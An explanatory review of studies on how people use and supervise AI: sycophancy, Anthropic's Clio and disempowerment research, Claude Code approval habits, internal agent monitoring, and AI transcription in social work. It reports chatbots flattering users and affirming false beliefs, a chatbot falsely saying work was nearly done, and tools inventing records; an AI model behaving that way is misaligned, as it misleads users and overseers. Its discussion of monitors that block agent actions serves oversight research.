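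In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, some users defended ChatGPT's sycophancy, saying its affirmation had helped them through trauma or isolation, or helped them recognise abuse. One, who described themselves as a mental-health practitioner, called it healing. The researchers conclude that developers should adjust sycophancy to the situation rather than remove it everywhere, and should challenge users more where health or safety is at stake. They counted emotional words to estimate that positive feelings appeared in 9.96% of the discussions and negative ones in 9.46%. These figures aren't evidence that opinion was evenly divided, because counting words can't show whether a happy comment was about flattery.

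The testimony deserves weight, because these people know whether they felt better. But they can't know how they would have fared with a chatbot that sometimes disagreed, and harmful flattery would also make them feel better. Noshin and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues suggesting that validation from a chatbot can make people less willing to repair their relationships. In conversation logs, users similarly tend to give higher ratings to conversations that could weaken their own judgement.

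The same problem arises with agents, which may please users by not asking questions they should ask. An office manager might be happy with an agent that books a hall without asking whether any guest uses a wheelchair. Twitter users could all see the same badly cropped picture and test the cropping with pictures of their own, but the manager's booking is in her private mailbox, so other people can't compare it with theirs unless she notices the problem and posts about it.

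## Do conversation logs show people handing over their judgement?

Conversation logs show people asking a chatbot to judge and decide for them, and often accepting the answer without argument. The logs rarely show what people did next and can't show whether someone was later glad of the advice. In the largest study so far, the most serious cases ranged from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude, depending on the kind of judgement. A milder pattern, in which users handed over some significant decisions, appeared in about 1 in 110 conversations.

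A provider's usage log can show how common a problem is. The users who exposed ChatGPT's flattery had no way to find that out. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so a company that let researchers read the log would compromise its users' privacy.

### How Clio analyses private chats

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has language models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that works as follows:

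1. *Summarise.* A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. *Cluster.* A program turns each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. *Drop small clusters.* Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
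4. *Describe.* A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. *Check.* Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

If a woman asks Claude whether to leave her husband and mentions his name and their village, an analyst using Clio would see, at most, that some number of conversations included requests for advice about ending a marriage. Anthropic says its employees cannot access raw conversations through Clio.

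Clustering can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam, a pattern that no single conversation would have shown.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, although real conversations are probably messier. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. However, Clio's privacy protections carry no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that determined outsiders could make the researchers' own copy of Clio leak information from invented medical chats.

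### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that might weaken people's control over their own lives. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species (*reality distortion*). It might press her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest (*value judgement distortion*). Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to write her public comment, which then fails to express her view (*action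 distortion*).

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. The patient could always lose out, but nothing has gone wrong if the treatment is what the patient would want. Disempowerment is *actualised* when the distortion happens. They looked for signs of this in what users wrote, such as regret at having followed Claude's advice.

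On this definition, a person can hand over a decision without being disempowered. If an office manager's agent books the hall she would have chosen herself, the agent has made the decision, but the choice still fits her values. Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still gets where she wants to go. The measure closest to handing over judgement is therefore the potential for action distortion, which arises when a user largely delegates actions that involve her values.

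### How often it happened

The researchers took a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from personal Claude accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each form of disempowerment in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives approximate rates among all 1.5 million conversations, from Anthropic's summary of the study.

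| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion potential is the rarest form at the severe level and the most common at the other two. The rating scale probably explains much of this. A severe rating requires a user to outsource many decisions in several areas of life, which is hard to see in one conversation. A moderate rating requires only that the user regularly delegates some significant decisions or keeps asking what to do. The moderate figure is therefore the better measure of how often people let a chatbot decide for them.

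In one cluster, according to Clio's description, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users came back for the next line. Personal relationships were the most common subject of action distortion potential, followed by careers. Users mostly asked to be told what to say and answered with words like "perfect". The most common source of reality distortion potential was Claude agreeing too readily with what users already believed, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Such conversations tended to escalate, while those about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level.

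Opus 4.5 found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, writing "it wasn't me". The model found no actualised value judgement distortion.

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, about 8% in the paper and about 9.5% in the chart on Anthropic's website. Health and wellness, and society and culture, came next at roughly 5% each. About 40% of conversations involved software development, but its rate was below 1%.

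This contrast comes partly from the method. The first model screened out purely technical conversations, and the rating scale counts help with technical tasks as having no disempowerment potential. A programmer who accepts every line of Claude's code unread would probably be rated "none", even though Claude had made dozens of design choices for him. The low figure for software therefore doesn't show that programmers make their own decisions. The sample also left out business accounts, where people are most likely to delegate decisions that affect others.

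Opus 4.5 also rated four *amplifying factors*, which the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, was the most common, at about 1 in 300 conversations. Emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it and treating it as an authority were rarer. Conversations rated higher on these factors were mostly rated higher on disempowerment potential too. But the same model gave both sets of ratings from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed troubling overall may have received high ratings on everything.

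### The rise during 2025, and the approval ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

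The researchers say they can't identify the cause. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. A new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People discussed relationships and other high-risk subjects more often, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started giving ratings.

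Better models could even raise the rate of disempowerment potential by themselves. If 50 of 100 rated conversations are complaints about simple mistakes and 4 have disempowerment potential, the rate is 4%. If the model improves and the complaints fall to 20, the same 4 conversations are now among 70, and the rate is 5.7%. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that people in general were handing over more of their judgement.

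Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three forms. Where Opus 4.5 saw signs that users had acted on the advice, ratings were below average for action distortion, which isn't surprising, since the main sign of it was regret. They were still above average for reality distortion, probably because people who have come to believe something false don't know that it is false.

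The researchers also report low ratings for actualised value judgement distortion. These ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers had found no genuine example to test that label on.

OpenAI had partly blamed such ratings for ChatGPT's flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which are used in training to score answers by how much people would prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. So the preference model neither favored disempowering answers, as users seemed to, nor selected against them. The model that graded how disempowering the answers were was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

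### Can the labels be trusted?

The rates depend on how well Opus 4.5 judged the conversations. As a check, one person rated 50 English conversations on seven scales (the three forms of potential and the four amplifying factors), giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the scales have only four levels, so a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe".

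The check also used only one human rater, so it doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of delusional conversations, two research assistants who graded similar behaviour agreed only moderately. All 50 conversations in the check came from the thumbs data, because users who give a rating share the text with Anthropic. The check therefore didn't cover the ordinary conversations used to calculate the headline rates.

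Fifty conversations are far too few to test a label as rare as severe reality distortion potential. Opus 4.5 applied it to about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it graded. If it had wrongly applied the label to 1 in 150 of all those it graded, around 735 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations could easily contain none of them. The process probably missed some real cases too. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the first model filtered out about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for some form of potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

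Another problem is that Claude graded Claude. A model that tends to be too agreeable may fail to flag an agreeable answer, and Opus 4.5 had itself produced about 13% of the conversations in that week's traffic. The human check gives some protection, but only for the cases it covered. Having another company's model grade the same conversations would be a stronger test, but Anthropic would have to arrange it. The researchers have published their instructions to the model, so outsiders can at least apply the same scales to public collections such as WildChat.

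Outsiders had no access to the data for this study. In spring 2026, Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, design their own studies and run them through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each institution, paid for the runs and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. This is an improvement because the outside researchers chose the questions, but they still depended on the company's tool and saw only the results Anthropic released.

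The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so even perfect labels would miss patterns across conversations. A man who opens a new chat every evening for a month to ask whether he should text his former girlfriend would appear as thirty unrelated, mild cases. The rates also describe conversations, not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the cases. If someone followed bad advice and never returned to that chat, the logs would not show it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actualised disempowerment are probably too low, and they recommend interviewing users.

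### Asking the users

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) is an ethnography that did interview users, though not the same ones. It studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 40 of them. The main participants all used a chatbot daily, but the 51 seem to include at least one friend or relative who joined an interview, and the paper doesn't report whether these people were daily users too.

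The main participants first recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI. The researchers then visited them at home or at work for interviews of about two hours, in which many participants went through their recent chats. Four people in each country also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, which let the researchers compare the two accounts. Finally, 12 people responded to the researchers' early conclusions in a follow-up interview. A few hours per person is short for an ethnography, and far less time than the CANS fieldworkers spent with caseworkers.

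Participants most often reported that AI had increased their *agency*, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. The researchers sorted these gains into getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and, least commonly, finding a way through complex systems. A father in Singapore said that AI had taught him enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good.

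These gains mattered more to people than mistakes did. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. An American medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Beacock and colleagues argue that these users judged AI more by how it made them feel about themselves than by how well it worked, whereas researchers have long assumed that people stop relying on machines that fail them.

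Even so, many participants were worried. One man stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum because he feared he was "getting dumb". People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains, while a few confident people with stable lives reported none. People with little confidence in their own judgement deferred to AI more. One woman kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its version was better than hers, then blamed herself for the wasted time.

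The sample limits what these results can show because the researchers deliberately chose committed users, leaving out people who had tried a chatbot and given it up, perhaps because they regretted relying on it. Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, funded the study, and four of the nine authors work there. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, and that AI may help people now while weakening their abilities later.

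### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Beacock and colleagues recorded whether people felt more capable, while Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people's beliefs, judgements and actions might no longer be accurate or their own. Both can be true of the same person. For example, if a chatbot wrongly convinces a woman that her partner is manipulating her and she leaves him, she may still feel more decisive.

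One participant in the ethnography, whom the researchers call Angela, shows how hard such cases are to judge. She had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, and she described her chatbot as her "advisor" and "big sister". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, getting an abusive manager fired and helping her leave her partner. A model rating her conversations for signs of disempowerment would probably have marked her as vulnerable and dependent, and might have flagged the advice about her partner as potential action distortion. Angela, however, thought she was taking charge of her life. It is impossible to tell from the interviews whether what the chatbot told her about her partner was fair, or from a transcript whether she was better off without him.

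Interviews and log analysis are likely to err in different ways. Interviews may miss people who were misled and don't know it. Thumbs ratings suggest that such people exist, since users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Log analysis may flag people who are using AI sensibly. For example, a participant in Singapore had AI draft her work emails, and said that her male colleagues had begun to take her more seriously and that she was earning more. Her logs might make her look unable to write to a colleague without help.

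Both studies found that people seek out this help and like it. In both, the people under the most strain relied on AI for the most personal matters, although the two samples mostly used different chatbots and covered different months in a period of rapid change. The studies would conflict only if the same person's transcript showed her losing control of a decision while her life showed the opposite. Neither study could match transcripts to people's lives.

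Researchers could study this by asking volunteers to share their chats and then interviewing them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly combined a month of people's conversations with a companion chatbot called Day with interviews that gradually revealed how it worked. It examined who seemed to be steering the conversation, so it wasn't designed to show who made the decisions in people's lives. To show that, researchers would need to pick out decisions in the chats, such as leaving a job or confronting a relative, and ask about each one months later. They should also ask someone else who was affected, because a person who acted on a false belief may not have realised it was false.

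## What do usage records show about how closely people supervise agents?

Usage records show that people let agents do more without approval as they get used to them. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking permission about twice as often as beginners do, and they also interrupt it more. The records don't show whether experienced users supervise it better or just less, because clicks and commands don't show what users were paying attention to.

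Chat logs rarely show what people did with the advice they got. An agent's log can show more, such as whether it paid the deposit on a hall for an office manager and whether she approved the payment first.

### Turns, approvals and interruptions

The main study of such logs, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used Clio, the same tool as the study of conversations, to analyze millions of interactions. Some came from Claude Code, which reads and changes files and runs commands on the user's computer. It is mainly for programmers, but a bookkeeper could also use it to rename a year's invoices and total them by supplier.

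Three measurements from Claude Code bear on supervision:

- *Turn length* is the time Claude works after a message before it stops.
- *Automatic approval* means that Claude acts without asking. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, by default the program requests permission for every file it writes and every command it runs. Users can switch these requests off, and the study counted how often they did.
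- *Interruption* means that the user stops Claude partway through a turn. The study gives the share of turns in which this happened.

The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Only about one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than this, so ordinary turns could have stayed the same length throughout. A long turn also isn't necessarily unsupervised, since the user may watch the whole time.

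The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models don't fully explain it, and that people allow Claude less independence than it could handle. As further evidence, it cites METR's estimate that a model could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, though it acknowledges that this measures the person's working time, not the model's. An agent might do five hours of a bookkeeper's work in 20 minutes, so the gap between five hours and 45 minutes is weak evidence. The smooth rise is better evidence, although a steady increase in heavy users could also have caused it.

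Automatic approval rose with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything in advance about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic calls this a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some of these users may simply have been changing a cautious default to suit their preferences. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones.

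### Better-placed supervision, or less of it?

The two increases seem to point in opposite directions, but they could both be true if experienced users supervise where it matters. The bookkeeper stops approving each file rename once she learns that Claude does them reliably, but she steps in when she sees it merging two suppliers with similar names. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the findings this way, reporting that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

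She may not have read the earlier requests carefully before approving them anyway. After 50 requests to rename a file, most people will approve without reading. Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests, but we can't tell from this figure how carefully they checked. If Claude rarely does anything wrong, a careful user would also approve nearly everything.

The less comforting reading is that people supervise less, and interrupt more because they have turned off approval requests. A user who is asked to approve every action can refuse one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns the requests off, interrupting is the only way to stop Claude. In an invented example, a beginner refuses an action in 10% of turns and interrupts in another 5%, so she corrects Claude in 15% of turns. An experienced user with the requests off interrupts in 9%. Her interruption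 rate is nearly double the beginner's, but she corrects Claude less often.

Turn length also matters. If a beginner's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 20, then the beginner's 5 interruptions per 100 turns come to one every 200 actions, and the experienced user's 9 come to one every 222. The experienced user would be interrupting slightly less often per action Claude took.

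People sometimes interrupt Claude to add something they forgot to mention, not to correct it. Claude also stops itself, and AI Agent Economy's blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that it paused to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses help when Claude is unsure, but Claude won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

Anthropic could test these readings with data it probably already has. It could add refusals to interruptions and divide by the number of actions, which would remove the mechanical effect. It could also check how soon users interrupt after a wrong step. A user who stops Claude within ten seconds was probably watching, while one who stops it 20 minutes later may have just returned to the screen. The logs should also show some mistakes that users discovered afterwards, such as when the bookkeeper writes that the March invoices have vanished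 and asks for them back. If experienced users supervise better, they should make fewer of these late discoveries on tasks of the same difficulty.

Usage logs can't show mistakes that nobody noticed. To count those, researchers would have to plant some. For example, they could give beginners and experienced users the same folder, containing two suppliers whose names differ by one letter, and record who stops the agent from merging them. Interviews and experiments with people who supervise agents come closer to measuring unnoticed mistakes than any usage log does.

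Claude Code's newer "auto mode" will make the logs harder to interpret. In this mode, a program screens each action for possible damage, such as deleting many files, before Claude carries it out. No person checks each step in such a session, but an auditor who counts it as automatically approved would be wrong to conclude that the actions went unchecked.

### When the users change and their habits don't

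A rate for all users together depends on who they are. Suppose new users approve everything in advance in 20% of their sessions and experienced users do so in 40%. If experienced users account for 20% of all sessions, the overall rate is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

Later, newcomers become scarcer and experienced users account for 60% of sessions. The rate is now

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%.

If newcomers use automatic approval less often than experienced users, the overall rate could rise by a third because many newcomers gave up on the product, even if nobody changed their habits.

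A rush of newcomers can also hide a real change. If both groups' rates then rose by five points while the experienced users' share fell back to 20%, the overall rate would fall from 32% to 29%, even though both groups had become more willing to let Claude act. Analysts usually correct for this by applying the original shares, 80% newcomers and 20% experienced users, to each later pair of rates. In the first example this gives 24% both times, which is the right figure for judging whether habits changed.

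Anthropic's main figure avoids this problem by plotting automatic approval against the number of sessions a user has had. But a similar problem can arise along that curve because some users drop out, and those who like automatic approval may be more likely to stay. Suppose that 20 of 100 beginners always approve everything in advance and 80 never do, and that 15 of the 20 but only 20 of the 80 reach their 750th session. The rate of automatic approval would rise from 20% to 43% (15 of 35) even though no user changed their behavior.

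The people at the far end of the real curve are unusual. The curve includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions by then would have taken about five a day, including weekends. Some of the rise is probably a real change in habits, but finding out would mean following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th.

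### A million actions through the API

The study examined 998,481 *tool calls* by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models through its API. A tool call is a single action, such as looking up a customer's address or sending an email. The study rated the calls for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent was acting.

An action's risk and autonomy ratings can differ. If an employee of a letting agency tells an agent to refund a tenant's deposit, the refund carries some risk but shows little autonomy. If the agent decides for itself to check the weather before arranging a roof repair, it acts with more autonomy and almost no risk. A person should probably check most closely the actions that rate high on both, such as refunding a deposit because the agent judged the tenant's complaint fair.

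The ratings are weaker evidence about supervision than the Claude Code figures. The letting agency, not Anthropic, designs the screen on which its staff approve refunds, so Anthropic's record may not show whether anyone looked at it. The results also depend on whether an analyst counts calls or errands. If an agent makes 40 harmless lookups and then one payment on each errand, only about 2% of its calls involve money, but every errand does. The agent will look much safer to an analyst who counts calls than to one who counts errands, and the person responsible for the payments will care about errands.

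### What people publish on GitHub

Logs like these belong to the companies that run the models. Outsiders can see another kind of record, the instructions people write for their agents and publish. Many of them are on GitHub, a site where people share code. A *skill* is a file that tells an agent how to do a particular job, with a short description at the top and the full instructions below. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used these files to estimate which occupations are handing tasks to agents:

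1. They started from 3.8 million skill files that were public in July 2026. They removed those they couldn't retrieve, those with thin descriptions or no instructions, those not in English and those unrelated to work, and then deleted duplicates. This left 887,568.
2. They took about 18,000 statements of what people do at work from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.
3. A program turned each skill's description and each work task into numbers, as Clio does with its summaries, and calculated how similar each skill was to each task.
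4. They averaged each task's similarity to all the skills, then averaged the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to the important ones.

The result, which they call the Agentic Adoption Index, is

AAIⱼ = Σₜ wⱼₜ × (1/|S|) Σₛ sim(t, s)

for occupation j, where w is the importance of task t, S is the set of skills and sim is the similarity between a task and a skill. Computer programmers came first of 748 occupations, at 0.191, and management analysts and technical writers were also near the top. Oral surgeons came last, at 0.041, and roofers and bartenders weren't far above them. The numbers have no meaning on their own and are useful only for comparing occupations.

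Scores rose with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay among those that require a master's or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly trained professionals do work that is hard to spell out in advance, or have more freedom to decide when to write it down. The pattern could also reflect who publishes their instructions. A law firm has good reasons to keep its instructions for reviewing contracts off GitHub, and the researchers describe most contributors as technically sophisticated early adopters.

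Lee and colleagues argue that a skill is better evidence of delegation than a chat log, because someone took the trouble to define the job and hand it over. That is reasonable, but a skill file is evidence only of what they call "intended delegation". Its author may have run it every morning for months, or tried it once. She may not belong to the occupation whose work it covers. For example, a programmer can write a skill for chasing unpaid invoices that no bookkeeper ever uses. And because the researchers removed duplicates, a skill that 1,000 people had copied unchanged would count the same as one that nobody had copied.

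Lee and colleagues' index correlated at 0.562 with a measure of which tasks AI could learn to do and at 0.256 with a measure of how much each occupation's work shows up in people's actual use of Claude. The second correlation may be lower partly because that measure mostly reflects conversations rather than agents. They conclude that for now the index reflects the potential for agents to take over tasks more than it reflects their current use.

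The averaging in step 4 is another problem, because it gives little weight to a few close matches. Suppose 1% of skills match a task almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.9, and the rest are unrelated, with a similarity of 0.05. The task scores about 0.06. A task that vaguely resembles every skill, with a similarity of 0.15, scores more than twice as high, although nobody has written a skill for it. General office work described in the language of software could therefore rank above a specialised job that agents already do well.

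The index can't show how closely people supervise these agents, but the skill files may contain some evidence. The comparison used only the files' short descriptions, and the instructions below them may tell the agent when to stop and ask. For example, a skill for booking venues could require the agent to show the manager the entrance and the price before it pays. Counting such instructions by occupation would give a rough picture of how much oversight people plan, but the logs would still be needed to find out how much takes place.

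### How much of its research Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power. News coverage focused on the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of this research and development.

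The word comes from a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the levels that matter here:

- At *AL0*, AI has no part in the work.
- At *AL3*, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task while a person directs it closely.
- At *AL4*, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.
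- At *AL5*, AI works alone, from noticing the problem to putting the solution into use.

In the staff party example, an agent at AL3 would list halls, then compare prices, then draft the email, each at the manager's request. At AL4, the manager would ask for a hall under a certain price and look over what the agent did. At AL5, the agent would notice that the party was due and book a hall.

According to Mint, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. That leaves at least 64% at AL3, so in August a person was still closely directing most of the work. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

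Anthropic produced these ratings itself, using its own models to rate the work from internal records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat service. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Claude might overrate its own part in a project or miss a person's contribution that never reached Slack, such as a lunch conversation in which two researchers dropped a bad idea. Both errors would raise the figure. Anthropic has reason to want a high figure, which impresses investors, but also a low one, since its chief executive had just called for slower AI development, so it is hard to guess which way any bias from these motives would run.

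The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret, because a share above a threshold can jump when many tasks were just below it. If Claude had been doing most of the work on hundreds of projects, but with slightly too much direction to count as AL4, directing it a little less would move them all up at once. Staff may also have started recording their agents' work more fully between February and August. Anthropic could rule out part of this by having one model rate both months' records together and having people rate a sample without knowing the month.

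The share of the work an agent does also doesn't measure its share of the decisions. Suppose the manager's agent handles nine small errands for the party, such as ordering napkins, and she alone decides whether to hold the party at all after a round of redundancies. The agent has led 90% of the tasks, but not the most important one. The definition of AL4 includes a supervising person, so the index can't show how closely that person supervises. A researcher who checks every result and one who glances at the summary would both count towards the 26%.

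METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is consistent with the 26% but doesn't confirm it, since a company can speed up for many reasons. Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like the share that Claude leads.

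The figures on oversight received less attention but are more informative about supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month. A second program reviewed the transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and around 50 a week went to a person.

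Business Today reports that the second program flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If those are the same 100,000 transcripts, there were 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person saw about one in every one to two million this way. The researchers who gave the agents their tasks presumably read some of the others, but the figures don't show how many. A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed bad actions. Anthropic could find out by mixing known bad actions into the stream and counting how many the monitor stops.

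## What have field studies found in public-sector casework?

Field studies have found that language models save many caseworkers time and sometimes add things to a person's record that nobody said. The studies haven't shown whether the models change what officials decide, because none followed a case from the first conversation to the decision. In British social work, most of the evidence comes from interviews with social workers. The most careful experiments, in Los Angeles and Colorado, used invented clients and closed claims.

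### From a person's account to a decision

In casework, an official records what a person tells her, and she or someone else uses the record to make a decision. Suppose a widower tells a social worker that he manages well at home, but she notices that his fridge is empty. A manager who has never met him reads her notes and decides how much home care the council will pay for. The social worker doesn't control the budget, but she chooses whether her notes start with what he said or with the empty fridge. The caseworkers who raised children's CANS scores were using the same kind of discretion.

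Language models now enter this process at several points:

1. *Questions.* In a Colorado trial, a model drafted follow-up questions to people claiming unemployment benefit and their former employers.
2. *The record.* Transcription tools in British councils record a conversation and turn it into case notes or an assessment.
3. *The rules.* A chatbot in Los Angeles answers caseworkers' questions about who qualifies for which benefits.
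4. *The file.* Researchers in Canada used a model to look for signs of progress in child welfare notes.
5. *The application.* Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes an agent that searches an organisation's databases and fills in benefit forms, which the caseworker corrects and approves.

In all five cases, a person still formally makes the final decision, but how much they actually decide depends on what they do with the model's draft.

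### Transcription tools in 17 councils

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription in social work. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers and technical experts, as Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, explained in a webinar published as CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

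Most interviewees said the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. A few said they could work normal hours for the first time in years. Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that social workers mostly decided for themselves how to use the time they saved. One team leader thought this might change if managers set higher targets.

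The interviewees also described errors. One worker's draft mentioned symptoms of suicidal thinking that had never come up in the conversation. In Bruff's account, the worker removed the passage before the record reached the council's system, but according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's briefing, such false warnings have been reported in official records. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or included the weather and the family's pets when the worker needed a clear account of parents' arguments that were distressing a child. One social worker called the tool's language about children in her care "horrific".

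Everyone interviewed agreed that the social worker must check the draft and take responsibility for it, but they disagreed about what checking involves. Some went through every line and saved no time. Others read for two minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted the text into the council's system. Nobody said that errors had got into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Both accounts could be true if careful people were more willing to be interviewed. But people can't report errors they have missed, so interviews can't show how many went unnoticed.

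Checking also works better for some errors than for others. A social worker who was in the room will probably notice an invented remark about suicide, but she is less likely to notice if the tool consistently describes men's needs as more serious than women's, because each record will look reasonable by itself. Parker cites gender bias in summaries as one risk that frontline staff may be unable to detect. A matched audit would suit this problem better, for example by giving the tool the same conversation twice with only the person's sex changed.

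Councils also disagreed about where the tools belong, according to a detailed summary of the report by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law. Some ruled the tools out for *statutory* work, meaning assessments and inquiries that the law requires, while others allowed them if the worker reviewed the text and the person consented. Some but not all police forces prohibited AI recording in joint meetings. Individual social workers often had to decide for themselves. They could also face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate notes, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW).

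Regulators have sometimes banned generative AI after a bad error. Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025), in *AI is being used in social services*, describe a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft documents. The resulting text described a doll that had been used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy", and the state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection.

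### What happens before anyone checks

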